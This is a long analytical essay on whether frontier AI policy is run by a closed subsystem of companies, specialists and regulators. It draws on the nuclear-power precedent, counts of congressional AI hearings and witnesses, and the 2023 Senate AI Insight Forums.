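# Does a closed circle of labs, specialists and regulators govern frontier AI?

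## What a closed policy subsystem is and how to recognise one

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Since 2023, governments in Washington, London and Brussels have treated these models as a separate policy problem, with new testing bodies, hearings, summits and draft laws. Company staff, technical specialists and a small number of officials do much of the routine work. Political scientists have long asked whether similar groups in other fields, among them tobacco, pesticides and nuclear power, control the issue or only work on it.

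A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and experts who deal routinely with one issue. Every large government has many of them, since no president or parliament can attend to everything, and most just settle details that nobody else wants to settle. A subsystem is closed when a small group inside it controls access to decisions and a widely accepted view of the issue protects that control. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this a policy monopoly in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Most of the vocabulary for studying closure comes from their account of how monopolies form, last and break up.

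### How a policy monopoly holds, and how it breaks

A policy monopoly depends on two things. The first is an identifiable institutional structure, such as an agency and the committee that oversees it, that is responsible for the issue and limits who takes part in the process. The second is a policy image, the way people commonly understand the issue. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe an image as part fact and part emotional appeal. The image behind a monopoly usually touches core political values, and its defenders can explain it to the public in a sentence. Such images have appealed to progress, patriotism, economic growth and independence from foreign powers.

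The supports reinforce each other. People who regard a matter as a technical problem with a known solution have little reason to object when engineers and a specialised agency settle it, and as long as the engineers and the agency hold the information, few outsiders can offer a different description. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory, lists the habits that keep such a group together. Members break policy into pieces so small that few others have time to follow. They settle disagreements among themselves, because taking a grievance elsewhere lets in more people and dilutes their own influence. They present the subject as dull, technical or solved in principle. Specialist organisations also give officials information they lack in exchange for influence, and none of these practices requires a conspiracy or even bad faith.

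Policy stays stable because attention is scarce. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to its own specialists, which Baumgartner and colleagues call parallel processing. Congress as a whole and the president take up a few prominent issues at a time, which they call serial processing. While an issue stays with the specialists, complaints reach people who already agree on what the problem is, so pressure for change tends to die down and policy tends to move in small steps. This is negative feedback, like a thermostat keeping a room at one temperature.

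A monopoly breaks down through the opposite process, in which one change makes the next more likely. A rival image gives people outside the group a reason to think the matter concerns them. Some of them sit in or appeal to another venue, an institution with authority to decide the issue, such as a court, a different committee or a state legislature. Judges or legislators there have their own priorities and may find the rival image persuasive. Press coverage of their ruling or hearing spreads the image and gives more institutions a reason to step in. E. E. Schattschneider observed in 1960 that the losers of a private conflict try to widen it because a larger audience may contain allies.

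American crime policy went through such a loop in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which of the three came first, since each increased the others. Afterwards the three stopped moving together and specialists took charge of the issue again, but the new spending remained.

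The new venue need not be national. Baumgartner and Jones observe that American states led on welfare reform, and that most of the action behind the tobacco settlement came from the legal theories of Mississippi's attorney general, which others then copied. A new venue also doesn't guarantee a new policy, since reform that reaches the national agenda often loses its force before the decision. Baumgartner and Jones's 1991 article, in a passage reproduced in Hudson's *Subsystem collapse*, allows for degrees of collapse. By "collapse" they meant changes in a subsystem's organisation that let in interests not generally friendly to the industry, whether or not those interests then get the policy they want.

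The theory grew out of a handful of cases, so it is fair to ask how far to trust it. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), Baumgartner and Jones's proposal for the book, named eight issues, which they followed across the twentieth century through magazine indexes, *The New York Times*, congressional records and directories of associations. They later looked for the same pattern in the whole federal budget, using the yearly percentage change in sixty spending categories from 1947 to 2003. If budgets adjusted smoothly, these changes should form a bell curve. Instead, there were few moderate changes and far more tiny and enormous ones than a bell curve allows: by Cairney's account, 75 rises of more than 160 per cent in a set of about 3,300, where one might expect 15 to 20 outliers of any sort. This is good evidence that government policy tends to stay much the same and then change abruptly.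 It is much weaker evidence that closed groups are the reason, since limited attention alone could produce the same curve and budget tables don't record who took part in the decisions.

### Civilian nuclear power

To see which groups make up a closed subsystem, one has to look at specific cases, and Baumgartner and Jones's most fully developed case is nuclear power. Nuclear power is also the natural comparison for frontier AI, because it too was a powerful new technology with a small body of experts, military importance, secrecy and a promise of abundance.

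Congress built the institutional support in 1946, when it created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body in the executive branch, and a joint committee of eighteen senators and representatives to oversee it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), written when Congress was considering whether to copy the arrangement for the intelligence agencies, describes the joint committee's powers. All bills on atomic energy went to the committee, and when the House and Senate passed different versions, its own members reconciled them. The commission had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and other committees could not see the restricted data it worked with. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept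 them. He found out when he joined the joint committee in 1971.

These powers produced a monopoly only gradually. The joint committee was fairly passive from 1947 to 1949, then began to push the commission to expand its programmes, fought the Eisenhower administration over information in the mid-1950s, and had entrenched its position by about 1960. The Congressional Research Service attributes the committee's rise to personalities and circumstances as well as statute, and stresses the members' shared belief that the country should develop nuclear power.

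The nuclear industry began in 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build reactors. The same law gave the Atomic Energy Commission two conflicting jobs. According to *Our History*, published by the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the earlier commission had to encourage the use of nuclear power and also regulate its safety, without requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry. Nuclear power had a very favourable public image. Baumgartner and Jones recall that in 1955 Americans expected "atoms for peace" to make electricity "too cheap to meter" and to bring jobs, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. Public enthusiasm moved the government to act, but attention then faded and the details were left to the companies, the Atomic Energy Commission and the joint committee.

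Early opposition was local. Residents fought proposed reactors at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City, and the utilities withdrew both plans after the commission's staff signalled doubts. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) describes how these fights left activists with a wider grievance about secrecy and rule by experts, which one leading Californian opponent called "the tyranny of scientific priesthood". By one estimate that Benson cites, formal objections to reactor licences became the norm from about 1968. By then, the rival image was that reactors might be dangerous and that the people in charge of them might not be telling the truth about it.

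The new venue was the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 1971, in a case brought by opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, it ruled that the commission must write its own environmental impact statements and could not rely on the utilities' reports. Reactor licensing stopped for eighteen months. In August President Nixon appointed a new chairman, James Schlesinger, an economist who replaced a Manhattan Project chemist. Schlesinger chose not to appeal the ruling, and in October he told an industry audience not to expect the commission to fight the industry's political battles.

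The commission then held public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor core from melting in an accident, after the Union of Concerned Scientists had criticised its rules. The hearings opened in January 1972, ran for about a year and a half and produced over 20,000 pages of testimony. Participants included three states, several utilities, the four big reactor manufacturers and an alliance of sixty civic groups. Much of the damage to the commission came from inside it, as activists accused it of hiding its own engineers' uncertainty and intimidating staff who dissented. The joint committee was becoming divided in the same years, as some members began to worry about safety and others wanted to turn it into a general energy committee.

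Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. By then supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. Rival committees took over parts of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's jurisdiction, and several of its long-serving members retired or lost their seats in 1976. Congress abolished the committee by a statute dated 20 September 1977 (U.S. Congress, 1977). The accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the turning point, came a year and a half later.

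Benson's licensing figures fit this order of events. Construction permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling took 14 months to review on average, applications pending at the time of the ruling took 40, and those filed afterwards took 33. But review times had started to climb in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot be the whole cause. Benson places the inflection point at about 1970 and says his data do not settle causation. The timing suggests that the monopoly was weakening before any venue formally took power from it.

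The outsiders lost most of their arguments. Linda Cohen's 1979 study of licensing hearings, which Benson summarises, found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and upheld only four that she classed as major. Yet hearings with objections about accident safety took about eleven months longer than others. Cohen attributed the delay to the regulators' own uncertainty about reactor safety and found little sign that opponents were abusing the procedure. Opponents had influence because they made regulators face questions they could not quickly answer. They never had control, but the subsystem was no longer closed. The loss of the monopoly only partly explains the industry's later troubles, since high interest rates, lower forecasts of electricity demand and rapidly rising construction costs led utilities to abandon many reactors in the years that followed.

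### Iron triangles, issue networks and capture

The "triangle" in Benson's title is an iron triangle, the older name for a closed relationship among an agency, the legislators on its committee and a favoured interest group, each of which has something the others want. In his case, these were the Atomic Energy Commission, the joint committee and the electric utilities. The concept of a policy monopoly describes the same kind of relationship and adds the image, which explains why everyone else left the three groups alone. It also doesn't require those three kinds of member, so two companies and one testing laboratory could form a monopoly if the rest of government deferred to them.

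Hugh Heclo gave the best-known reply to the iron triangle in 1978. He called the concept "disastrously incomplete" because observers who looked for closed triangles missed the open networks of people around them. In these issue networks, participants come and go, vary in commitment, and gain entry by knowing the subject. Nobody has lasting control, and disputes seldom end in an orderly way. Heclo did not claim that such networks had replaced the closed arrangements. Cairney, discussing his argument, adds that a tight group can sit inside a loose network, which is the point that matters most for AI. A field may have hundreds of think-tank fellows, academics and campaigners at its conferences while a dozen people make the decisions. A long attendance list is therefore poor evidence of openness unless one also knows where decisions are made and whether the people on the list can affect them.

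Regulatory capture is an outcome in which the regulated industry's influence bends policy against the public interest, which is roughly how Wei and co-authors use the term in their study of AI companies' influence. Closure and capture can each occur without the other. A closed group of conscientious officials might produce sound rules, and an industry can win a fight that everyone was free to join. Showing capture requires some independent measure of what the public interest required, which is hard to get. In nuclear power, safety incidents provide a weak one. Benson found that reactors with longer reviews for their operating licences later reported fewer minor safety incidents, about 0.4 per cent fewer for each extra 1 per cent of review time. This is consistent with the view that the quick reviews of the closed years made reactors less safe, though it is a correlation and covers only low-level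 events.

The evidence for closure is more ordinary. Witness lists show who testifies in Congress and before which committees. Invitation lists, career histories and contracts show who meets whom and who depends on whom. Most of this is evidence of access, which is weaker than influence (changing a decision) and weaker still than control (determining who may take part and what they may decide). For example, the Atomic Energy Commission's critics had access by 1972, while the joint committee had control by about 1960.

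### A subsystem too young to have settled

All of these concepts suit fields with decades of history, but frontier AI has only a few years. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) use the term nascent subsystem for the early phase of a new issue, when participants' beliefs are not yet well established and it is unclear how they organise or whom they will work with. A nascent subsystem may become independent, or an older subsystem may absorb it. The obvious candidates to absorb frontier AI are national security, trade and technology policy, each with its own committees, agencies and habits.

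The participants whom a newcomer needs to know are these:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI build the leading American models.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the US Department of Commerce and tests models by agreement with the companies. Until 2025 its name was the US AI Safety Institute.
- UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, is a government research body that tests models and studies their risks but has no power to block a release. Until 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute.
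- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety practices.
- In Congress, the commerce, science and judiciary committees of both chambers all have some claim on AI, and none has the exclusive claim that the joint committee had on atomic energy.

Frontier AI policy is too new for its membership to show much either way. Unsettled membership in 2024 or 2025 would not show that the field will stay open, since the joint committee also spent its first years finding out what it could do. Three years of the same people at the same meetings would not show a monopoly either, since the nuclear one lasted more than twenty. The policy's image is a more telling sign at this stage, because a monopoly needs one that most people accept. Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, identifies three prominent ways of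 framing AI policy, as an economic, geopolitical or ethical matter, and notes that technology policy has traditionally been the domain of experts. He writes about AI in general, not only frontier models, but a field in which jobs, rivalry with China and harm to the public compete as the main concern does not yet have the single supportive image that nuclear power had in 1955.

### Four rival descriptions

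People who follow frontier AI policy disagree about what kind of politics it is, and their views fall under four descriptions. The table lists what we should expect to see if each is right.

| Description | Membership | Venues | Image | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed subsystem | The same companies, specialists and officials year after year; critics stay outside | One or two specialised bodies and a friendly committee | One favourable view that few people contest | Small adjustments for years, then possibly a sudden break |
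| Open issue network | Many participants, steady turnover, entry through knowledge | Several at once, none dominant | Rival images in open competition | Outcomes shift and no side wins for long |
| Rule by the president and his circle | Whoever has the president's ear | The White House, with agencies following orders | Whatever the president currently believes | Abrupt swings with elections, advisers and his own attention |
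| Companies deciding for themselves | Executives and their technical staff, with officials as guests | Company boards and safety teams | Builders know best, and voluntary promises are enough | Policy moves with competition, cost and accidents |

A dinner at which four chief executives advise the president fits both a closed subsystem and presidential rule, but a change of president separates the two. Cairney argues that the exchange of information for influence continues whichever party governs, so in a closed subsystem the same people should still be involved a year after an election, doing much the same work, perhaps under a new name. Under presidential rule, a new president should bring in new advisers and revoke the old orders.

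Presidential control is also limited because, as Baumgartner and colleagues' account of attention shows, a president can deal with only a few things at once. He may settle a prominent question, such as whether federal rules should override state laws, and never hear of a dispute about how to test a model for dangerous chemistry. If specialists quietly decide the questions he ignores, a closed subsystem exists alongside presidential rule, and it is useful to ask who makes which decisions.

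The difference between a closed subsystem and companies deciding for themselves lies in what government can refuse. The utilities needed a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, so access to the commission was worth guarding. If an AI company can release a model whatever a testing institute finds, it matters less who has access to the institute, and the closed group controls fairly little, however close its members are. Evidence would come from a case in which officials objected and the company wanted to go ahead.

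An open network is the hardest of the four to confirm because, as Heclo's critics argued, many people can take part in a debate while only a few make the decision. Confirming one would take cases, in more than one venue, in which participants from outside the companies and the testing bodies changed a result and the companies lost something they had tried to keep. The US states are a reasonable place to look first. Opponents of nuclear power could turn to state institutions when federal officials would not listen, and any state legislature that takes up frontier AI is a venue that no federal agency or company chose.

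## Who testifies in Congress, and before which committees

Congress leaves a fuller public record than any other institution that deals with frontier AI. Its committees publish the title, date and witness list of almost every open hearing, where members question invited speakers. Researchers who study policy monopolies have relied on these records for decades. In *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993) followed a series of issues through committee hearings and found that particular committees had a marked bias on the issues they handled, so the choice of committee can matter as much as the testimony.

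### What the records can measure

Four features of the hearing record help show whether a closed group governs frontier AI. The number of hearings shows how much attention the issue gets, and a closed group has little reason to want much. The number of committees holding them shows whether any one committee has an exclusive claim to the issue. Witness lists show what kinds of people the committees want to hear from and whether the same people return. Each hearing's title, which the committee's majority chooses, shows in a few words how the majority wants the issue to be understood.

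Political scientists measure how hearings on an issue are spread across committees with the Herfindahl index, which economists use for market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each committee's share of the hearings. It is 1 when one committee holds every hearing, and it falls towards zero as more committees share them equally. Suppose three committees hold 14, 4 and 2 of 20 hearings. Their shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the index is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If ten committees held two hearings each, the index would be 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of committees with equal shares that would produce the same figure, which is slightly under two in the first example and ten in the second.

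*Advocacy versus Certainty*, a study of committee territory from 1979 to 1993, calculated such an index for each issue and year, once for bill referrals and once for hearings without a bill. The two can differ because a committee may hold a hearing on almost anything but can act on a bill only if the bill is referred to it. King (1994) examined the House Commerce Committee's hearings from 1947 to 1990 and concluded that committees gain territory gradually, as one referral becomes a precedent for the next, and not through formal rule changes. That gives a committee a reason to hold hearings on a new subject before anyone has settled which committee is responsible for it.

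### Which committees hold AI hearings

Nobody seems to have published a full count of AI hearings for 2025 and 2026. The online tracker *Hearings* uses official congressional data, but its makers say it is incomplete. It also includes meetings on stone slabs and the Supreme Court because they were held by subcommittees with "Artificial Intelligence" in their names. Excluding these and routine business meetings, it lists 25 hearings on AI between May 2025 and April 2026. House Education and Workforce held six, House Energy and Commerce five, Senate Commerce three, and House Science and Senate Judiciary two each. The other seven were each held by a different committee, if the one entry without a named committee is counted as a separate committee. The concentration index is 0.14, about what it would be if seven committees had held equal numbers of hearings.

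The list has large gaps. It includes none of the four AI hearings from one week of September 2025 that the law firm Akin described in *AI Hearings* (2025). It also omits the four that K&L Gates' *Committees on Capitol Hill Continue Debate on Future of Emerging Technologies* (2025) covered that spring, before Senate Armed Services and three House committees. Adding those four, one of Akin's (before House Judiciary) and two more House hearings from May and June 2025 brings the total to 32 hearings before fourteen committees and lowers the index to 0.12. The omissions therefore make the field look slightly more concentrated than it is. The lobbying firm BGR Group likewise had the impression, in its *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), that almost every committee was holding hearings and introducing bills on AI.

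This is very different from nuclear power, where one joint committee received every atomic energy bill and the index for referrals would have been close to 1. But AI is a much wider subject than frontier AI. The six Education and Workforce hearings were about schools, training and workplaces, and had little to do with whether a company should release a powerful model. Eight of the 25 titles are closer to frontier AI, because they concern the national AI plan, biological risk or rivalry with China. Seven committees held those eight hearings, so this narrower group looks dispersed too, though the sample is small and a title is a poor guide to how much anyone said about frontier models. A count restricted to model testing might look quite different.

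On 14 January 2026, three House committees discussed different aspects of AI. Education and Workforce considered how to prepare students and workers, and Science examined the administration's AI plan, according to *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America* (2026), by the behavioural science federation FABBS. Foreign Affairs met on "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". *The Supply of Information and the Size of Government* (Jones, Baumgartner and de la Mare, 2005) explores the idea that such overlap is useful because competing committees encourage people to produce more information about policy.

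It also gives everyone, including the companies, more choice of forum. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) use the term "subsystem shopping" for advocates' efforts to attach a new issue to the existing policy area friendliest to them. Their evidence comes from state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI had no obvious institutional home. Congress offers similar opportunities, and a company that dislikes how the Judiciary Committee talks about copyright may get a better reception from a committee concerned with China.

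### Who normally testifies

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, provides the best baseline for judging a witness list. It covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witness appearances from 1960 to 2018, and sorts the witnesses into 18 types by employer. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25 per cent. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17 per cent, universities and think tanks 8 per cent, and labour unions 2 per cent. Over the same period, the number of witnesses fell to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

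The committee chair has the final say over who testifies, but since 1970 the rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. The mix of witnesses also depends on the stage of policymaking. When a committee is considering a specific bill, it invites more people from more kinds of organisation, and unions, trade associations and membership groups make up a larger share. When there is no bill yet, officials, researchers and corporations make up a larger share. Committees use these earlier hearings to learn about a subject, and Ban and colleagues found that officials and researchers give the most analytical testimony. Their measure, the share of words associated with analysis, is rough, but officials scored well above ordinary citizens.

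In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied emerging technologies for Congress since the 1970s. The House committees that had used it most were the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, which both now hold AI hearings. Ban and colleagues found that the share of researchers among the two committees' witnesses fell by at least 24 per cent relative to other committees after the office closed, although the committees might have been expected to call more outside scientists to replace it. Ban and colleagues suggest that finding the right experts takes staff who know the field, and Congress had lost many of them.

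### The six "Oversight of AI" hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI witnesses. It covers the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, under a Democratic majority. Leach classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of about three lines from 15 hours of recorded testimony into themes.

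Leach counts 21 witnesses when describing her method but later writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The figures here are counted from her Appendix A, which lists 21 people. She labels eight of them simply as tech industry, three as tech industry combined with academia or ethics research, and two as formerly tech industry. The remaining eight are four academics, three people from media companies or their trade associations, and one state official. Industry's share is therefore 38 per cent counting only those labelled simply as tech industry, 52 per cent with the combined labels, and 62 per cent with the former employees as well.

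We can compare the same 21 people with the long-run average if we sort them by the main job she lists for each, roughly as Ban and colleagues did.

| Main affiliation | All congressional witnesses, 1960–2018 | Six "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations (farm groups included) | 17% | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 7 of 21 (33%) |
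| Federal officials | 25% | 0 |
| State and local officials | 11% | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Labour unions | 2% | 0 |
| All others | 37% | 2 of 21 (10%), both invited as company insiders |

Business had three times its usual share of the 21 witnesses, and researchers had about four times theirs. No unions testified, but this means little because at their usual rate there would have been none or one. The lack of federal officials is more surprising, because at their usual rate there would have been about five, and exploratory hearings normally have more. The subcommittee turned to companies and professors to learn about AI rather than to the government's own specialists, who may well have testified before other committees. Six hearings chosen by one chair are also a small sample.

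The label "tech industry" also covers more than frontier AI companies. Among the witnesses given that label, only Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ran companies that build the leading models. Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM sent executives, and the remaining three witnesses came from small firms and were invited to a hearing on election deepfakes. One of the two witnesses labeled "formerly tech industry" was William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and spoke at a session on insiders' perspectives. Counting him as industry, alongside Altman, raises industry's share of witnesses but doesn't show whose side he took.

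Leach's main claim is that industry witnesses put forward three ideas about AI and senators took them up. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that his company hoped to help with climate change and cancer, but admitted that its current systems could not. At the second hearing the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. The second idea is that AI is inevitable, so trying to slow it is pointless. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies build technology that carries American values and that heavy regulation is foreign, or Chinese. Together these ideas resemble the 1950s image of nuclear technology, with its promises of abundance and national strength.

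Leach's examples are good evidence that senators and executives talked alike, but weaker evidence that the senators got the ideas from the executives. To show the inevitability theme passing from industry to Congress, she quotes NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third. Her nationalism section has a similar problem, since Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI at the first hearing, and the chief executive she quotes warning against the Chinese model appeared at the fifth. Both senators may have picked up the ideas earlier from companies outside the hearing room, from newspapers, or from older arguments about technology and China, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcripts. Leach also looked for dominant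 shared understandings and illustrated each with quotations, but did not count how often anyone disputed them.

The series did include dissent. Two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Blumenthal replied, in effect, that a pause would not happen. Leach fairly treats this as resignation to the technology, but in the same passage Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and too few law officers. He seems to want regulation but to have given up on a pause.

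A larger study of the same period points to more disagreement among members. Chamber of Progress, in *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), ran a topic model, a program that groups text by words that occur together, over 28 AI hearings from 2023. Chamber of Progress is an industry-funded group that calls itself centre-left and says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. It found that Republicans were far more likely to raise China and competitiveness, and Democrats to raise discrimination, misinformation and jobs. Over the year, members' attention also moved from a new federal agency for AI towards separate rules for separate risks and sectors. IBM's witness had asked for something similar in May, when she urged Congress to regulate specific uses of AI and not the technology itself. The shift could reflect industry influence, or simply the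 committee system, in which health committees write health rules and banking committees write banking rules.

### Witnesses and titles since 2025

For 2025 and 2026 there are only individual witness lists, but some names recur. Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had both testified in Blumenthal's series, appeared before Senate Commerce in May 2025 under a Republican chair, Ted Cruz. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*, Altman urged lawmakers to set rules in 2023. By the 2025 hearing, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, he suggested that industry could work out the right standards itself, while Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation". The same companies remained present after a change of party, as they would in a closed subsystem, but the change in Altman's message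 fits a different description, in which policy follows whoever is in power.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at three House hearings between May and September 2025, each before a different committee. The R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* describes the first, where he, a US Chamber of Commerce official and an investor sat opposite one witness for the Democrats. The House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists five witnesses for the second and marks one, the security expert Bruce Schneier, as the minority's choice. Lopsided panels like these are the ordinary result of majority rule and would tilt the other way under a Democratic House. Counting witnesses by employer can also mislead, since Thierer would be classed as a researcher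 although he was there to argue for overriding state AI laws.

Many AI panels since 2025 have had nobody from a frontier company. The witnesses at Senate Commerce's March 2026 hearing, "Less Hype, More Help", came from a medical AI firm, a robot maker, Siemens and the Brookings Institution. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes the panel as tilted three to one towards industry. That is accurate, but the industry witnesses mostly represented customers of the companies that build the largest models, or firms in related fields.

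Hearing titles have become more favourable to AI. In March 2023 a House Oversight subcommittee asked in a hearing title, "Are we ready for the tech revolution?" The chair of CAIDP, an advocacy group, testified that the country was not, and CAIDP reports that Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, agreed. In September 2025 Mace's subcommittee held a hearing called "Shaping Tomorrow". Of the 25 titles on the tracker, six begin "Building an AI-Ready America" and five present AI as a race or a contest with China. Only two plainly name a possible wrong by the AI industry or its products, one about chatbots and one about the copying of copyrighted works, though a different reader might add those on biosecurity and electricity bills. Republicans were already the party more concerned with China in 2023, so their control of both chambers explains much of this. More favourable titles don't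 amount to general acceptance. At the May 2025 hearing, whose title included "the Future of U.S. Leadership", the Democrat Lori Trahan called a proposed ban on state AI laws an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry", according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation*.

### What a full count would need, and what it would miss

A proper count would start with a rule for what makes a hearing an AI hearing, and a narrower one for frontier AI, applied to transcripts as well as titles. It would record each witness's employer, past employers and funders, which party invited them, whether a bill was under discussion, and what position they took. Much of this material already exists in *CoCoHD* (2024) and *C-QUERI* (2025), two research datasets built from hearings, and in the Congressional Hearing Database, whose *Congressional Witnesses* page lists 3,564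 people with their affiliations. Similar counts exist for other subjects. EESI (2025) counted 25 climate, energy and environment hearings in March and April 2025 and broke them down by chamber and committee. The *CoCoHD* paper gives 156 hearings on those subjects for 2023, against the 28 on AI that Chamber of Progress examined, so AI was still a fairly small subject for Congress that year. Bills would have to be counted separately. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Heonuk Ha describes finding a boom in AI legislation in Congress, with Democrats the more active party.

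Even a perfect count would treat very different events alike. The Senate series averaged two and a half hours a hearing, while Mace's session in September 2025 lasted 77 minutes, according to the attendance sheet of the House Oversight Committee (2025). An invitation also does not mean that a committee agrees with the witness. Committees can compel witnesses to appear, and chief executives of social media companies have faced hostile questions in Congress. A list of only names and employers would make their hearings look much like Altman's.

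The larger difficulty is that the committees holding hearings may not decide what becomes law. Jonathan Lewallen's *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?* (Niskanen Center, 2021) finds that committees hold fewer hearings on legislation than they used to, because power over lawmaking has moved to party leaders. A dozen committees can therefore discuss AI while a few leaders make the decisions, or nobody does. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee that discussed AI, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min). If he is right, the number of committees shows that access to the discussion is open but is little evidence of who has control.

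Some important contact also happens outside hearings, in private meetings and closed sessions such as the Senate's 2023 AI forums. In the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, Sarah West, the institute's managing director, attributes the friendly tone of Altman's first hearing partly to a private dinner he had held with lawmakers, which doesn't appear in any committee's records.

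## Invitation-only meetings in the Senate and the White House

Besides private dinners, Congress and the White House have held larger closed meetings on AI, which left a record of guest lists, written statements and press accounts. The host of such a meeting has more freedom than a committee chair, because the minority party has no right to call a guest, nobody has to publish a transcript, and reporters get in only if the host agrees. Guests therefore have better access than most hearing witnesses, though their host may be unable or unwilling to do what they ask.

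### The AI Insight Forums

The largest series of these meetings took place in the Senate in autumn 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, ran it with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. According to VentureBeat's *Senate will get crash course in AI this fall, says Schumer*, Schumer wanted forums instead of hearings because he thought a format built around senators' questions would not work for such a complicated subject.

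There were nine forums. The figures below come from the guest lists in Miller (2023), *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, which names almost all the guests.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Senators known to have attended, besides the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | AI in general | 22 | more than 60 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | at least 3 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | no list |
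| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 | no list |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 across both sessions that day |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | (as above) |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 5 |
| 6 December | Extreme risks | 17 | 2 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 |

Miller classifies the 108 guests at the first six forums as 44 from industry, nearly forty from civil society and fourteen from universities. Sorting the guests at the last three forums by main employer adds about 28 people from companies, investment firms, consultancies and trade groups. Industry therefore had roughly 72 of the 165 places, or 44 per cent, more than two and a half times its long-run share of congressional witnesses. Unions also had a larger share than at ordinary hearings, with 15 places (9 per cent) against 2 per cent of witnesses.

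People from the frontier AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had only about ten of the 165 places, but five of those were at the first forum, the only one that most senators attended. The Daily Beast, in *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* (2023), counted 13 technology chief executives among that day's 22 guests and only three researchers or user advocates, one of whom was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The count somewhat overstates the imbalance because it left out Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist whom CDIA's *Topics and Issues* lists as a guest.

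The 165 places went to about 160 different people. Miller says only two people attended more than once, but the lists show at least four: Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google; Alex Karp of Palantir; Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association; and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the union federation. Turnover was high for a supposedly closed group, although the same four senators chose all the guests.

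All nine forums excluded the press and the public. At the first, senators had to submit their questions in writing. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who attended, objected to billionaires lobbying Congress in private "with no questions asked". Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that monopolists were telling senators how to write rules that would maximise their own profits. Hawley was also leading a rival effort with Richard Blumenthal. The two had already proposed licences for AI companies and had held their own hearing the day before the first forum.

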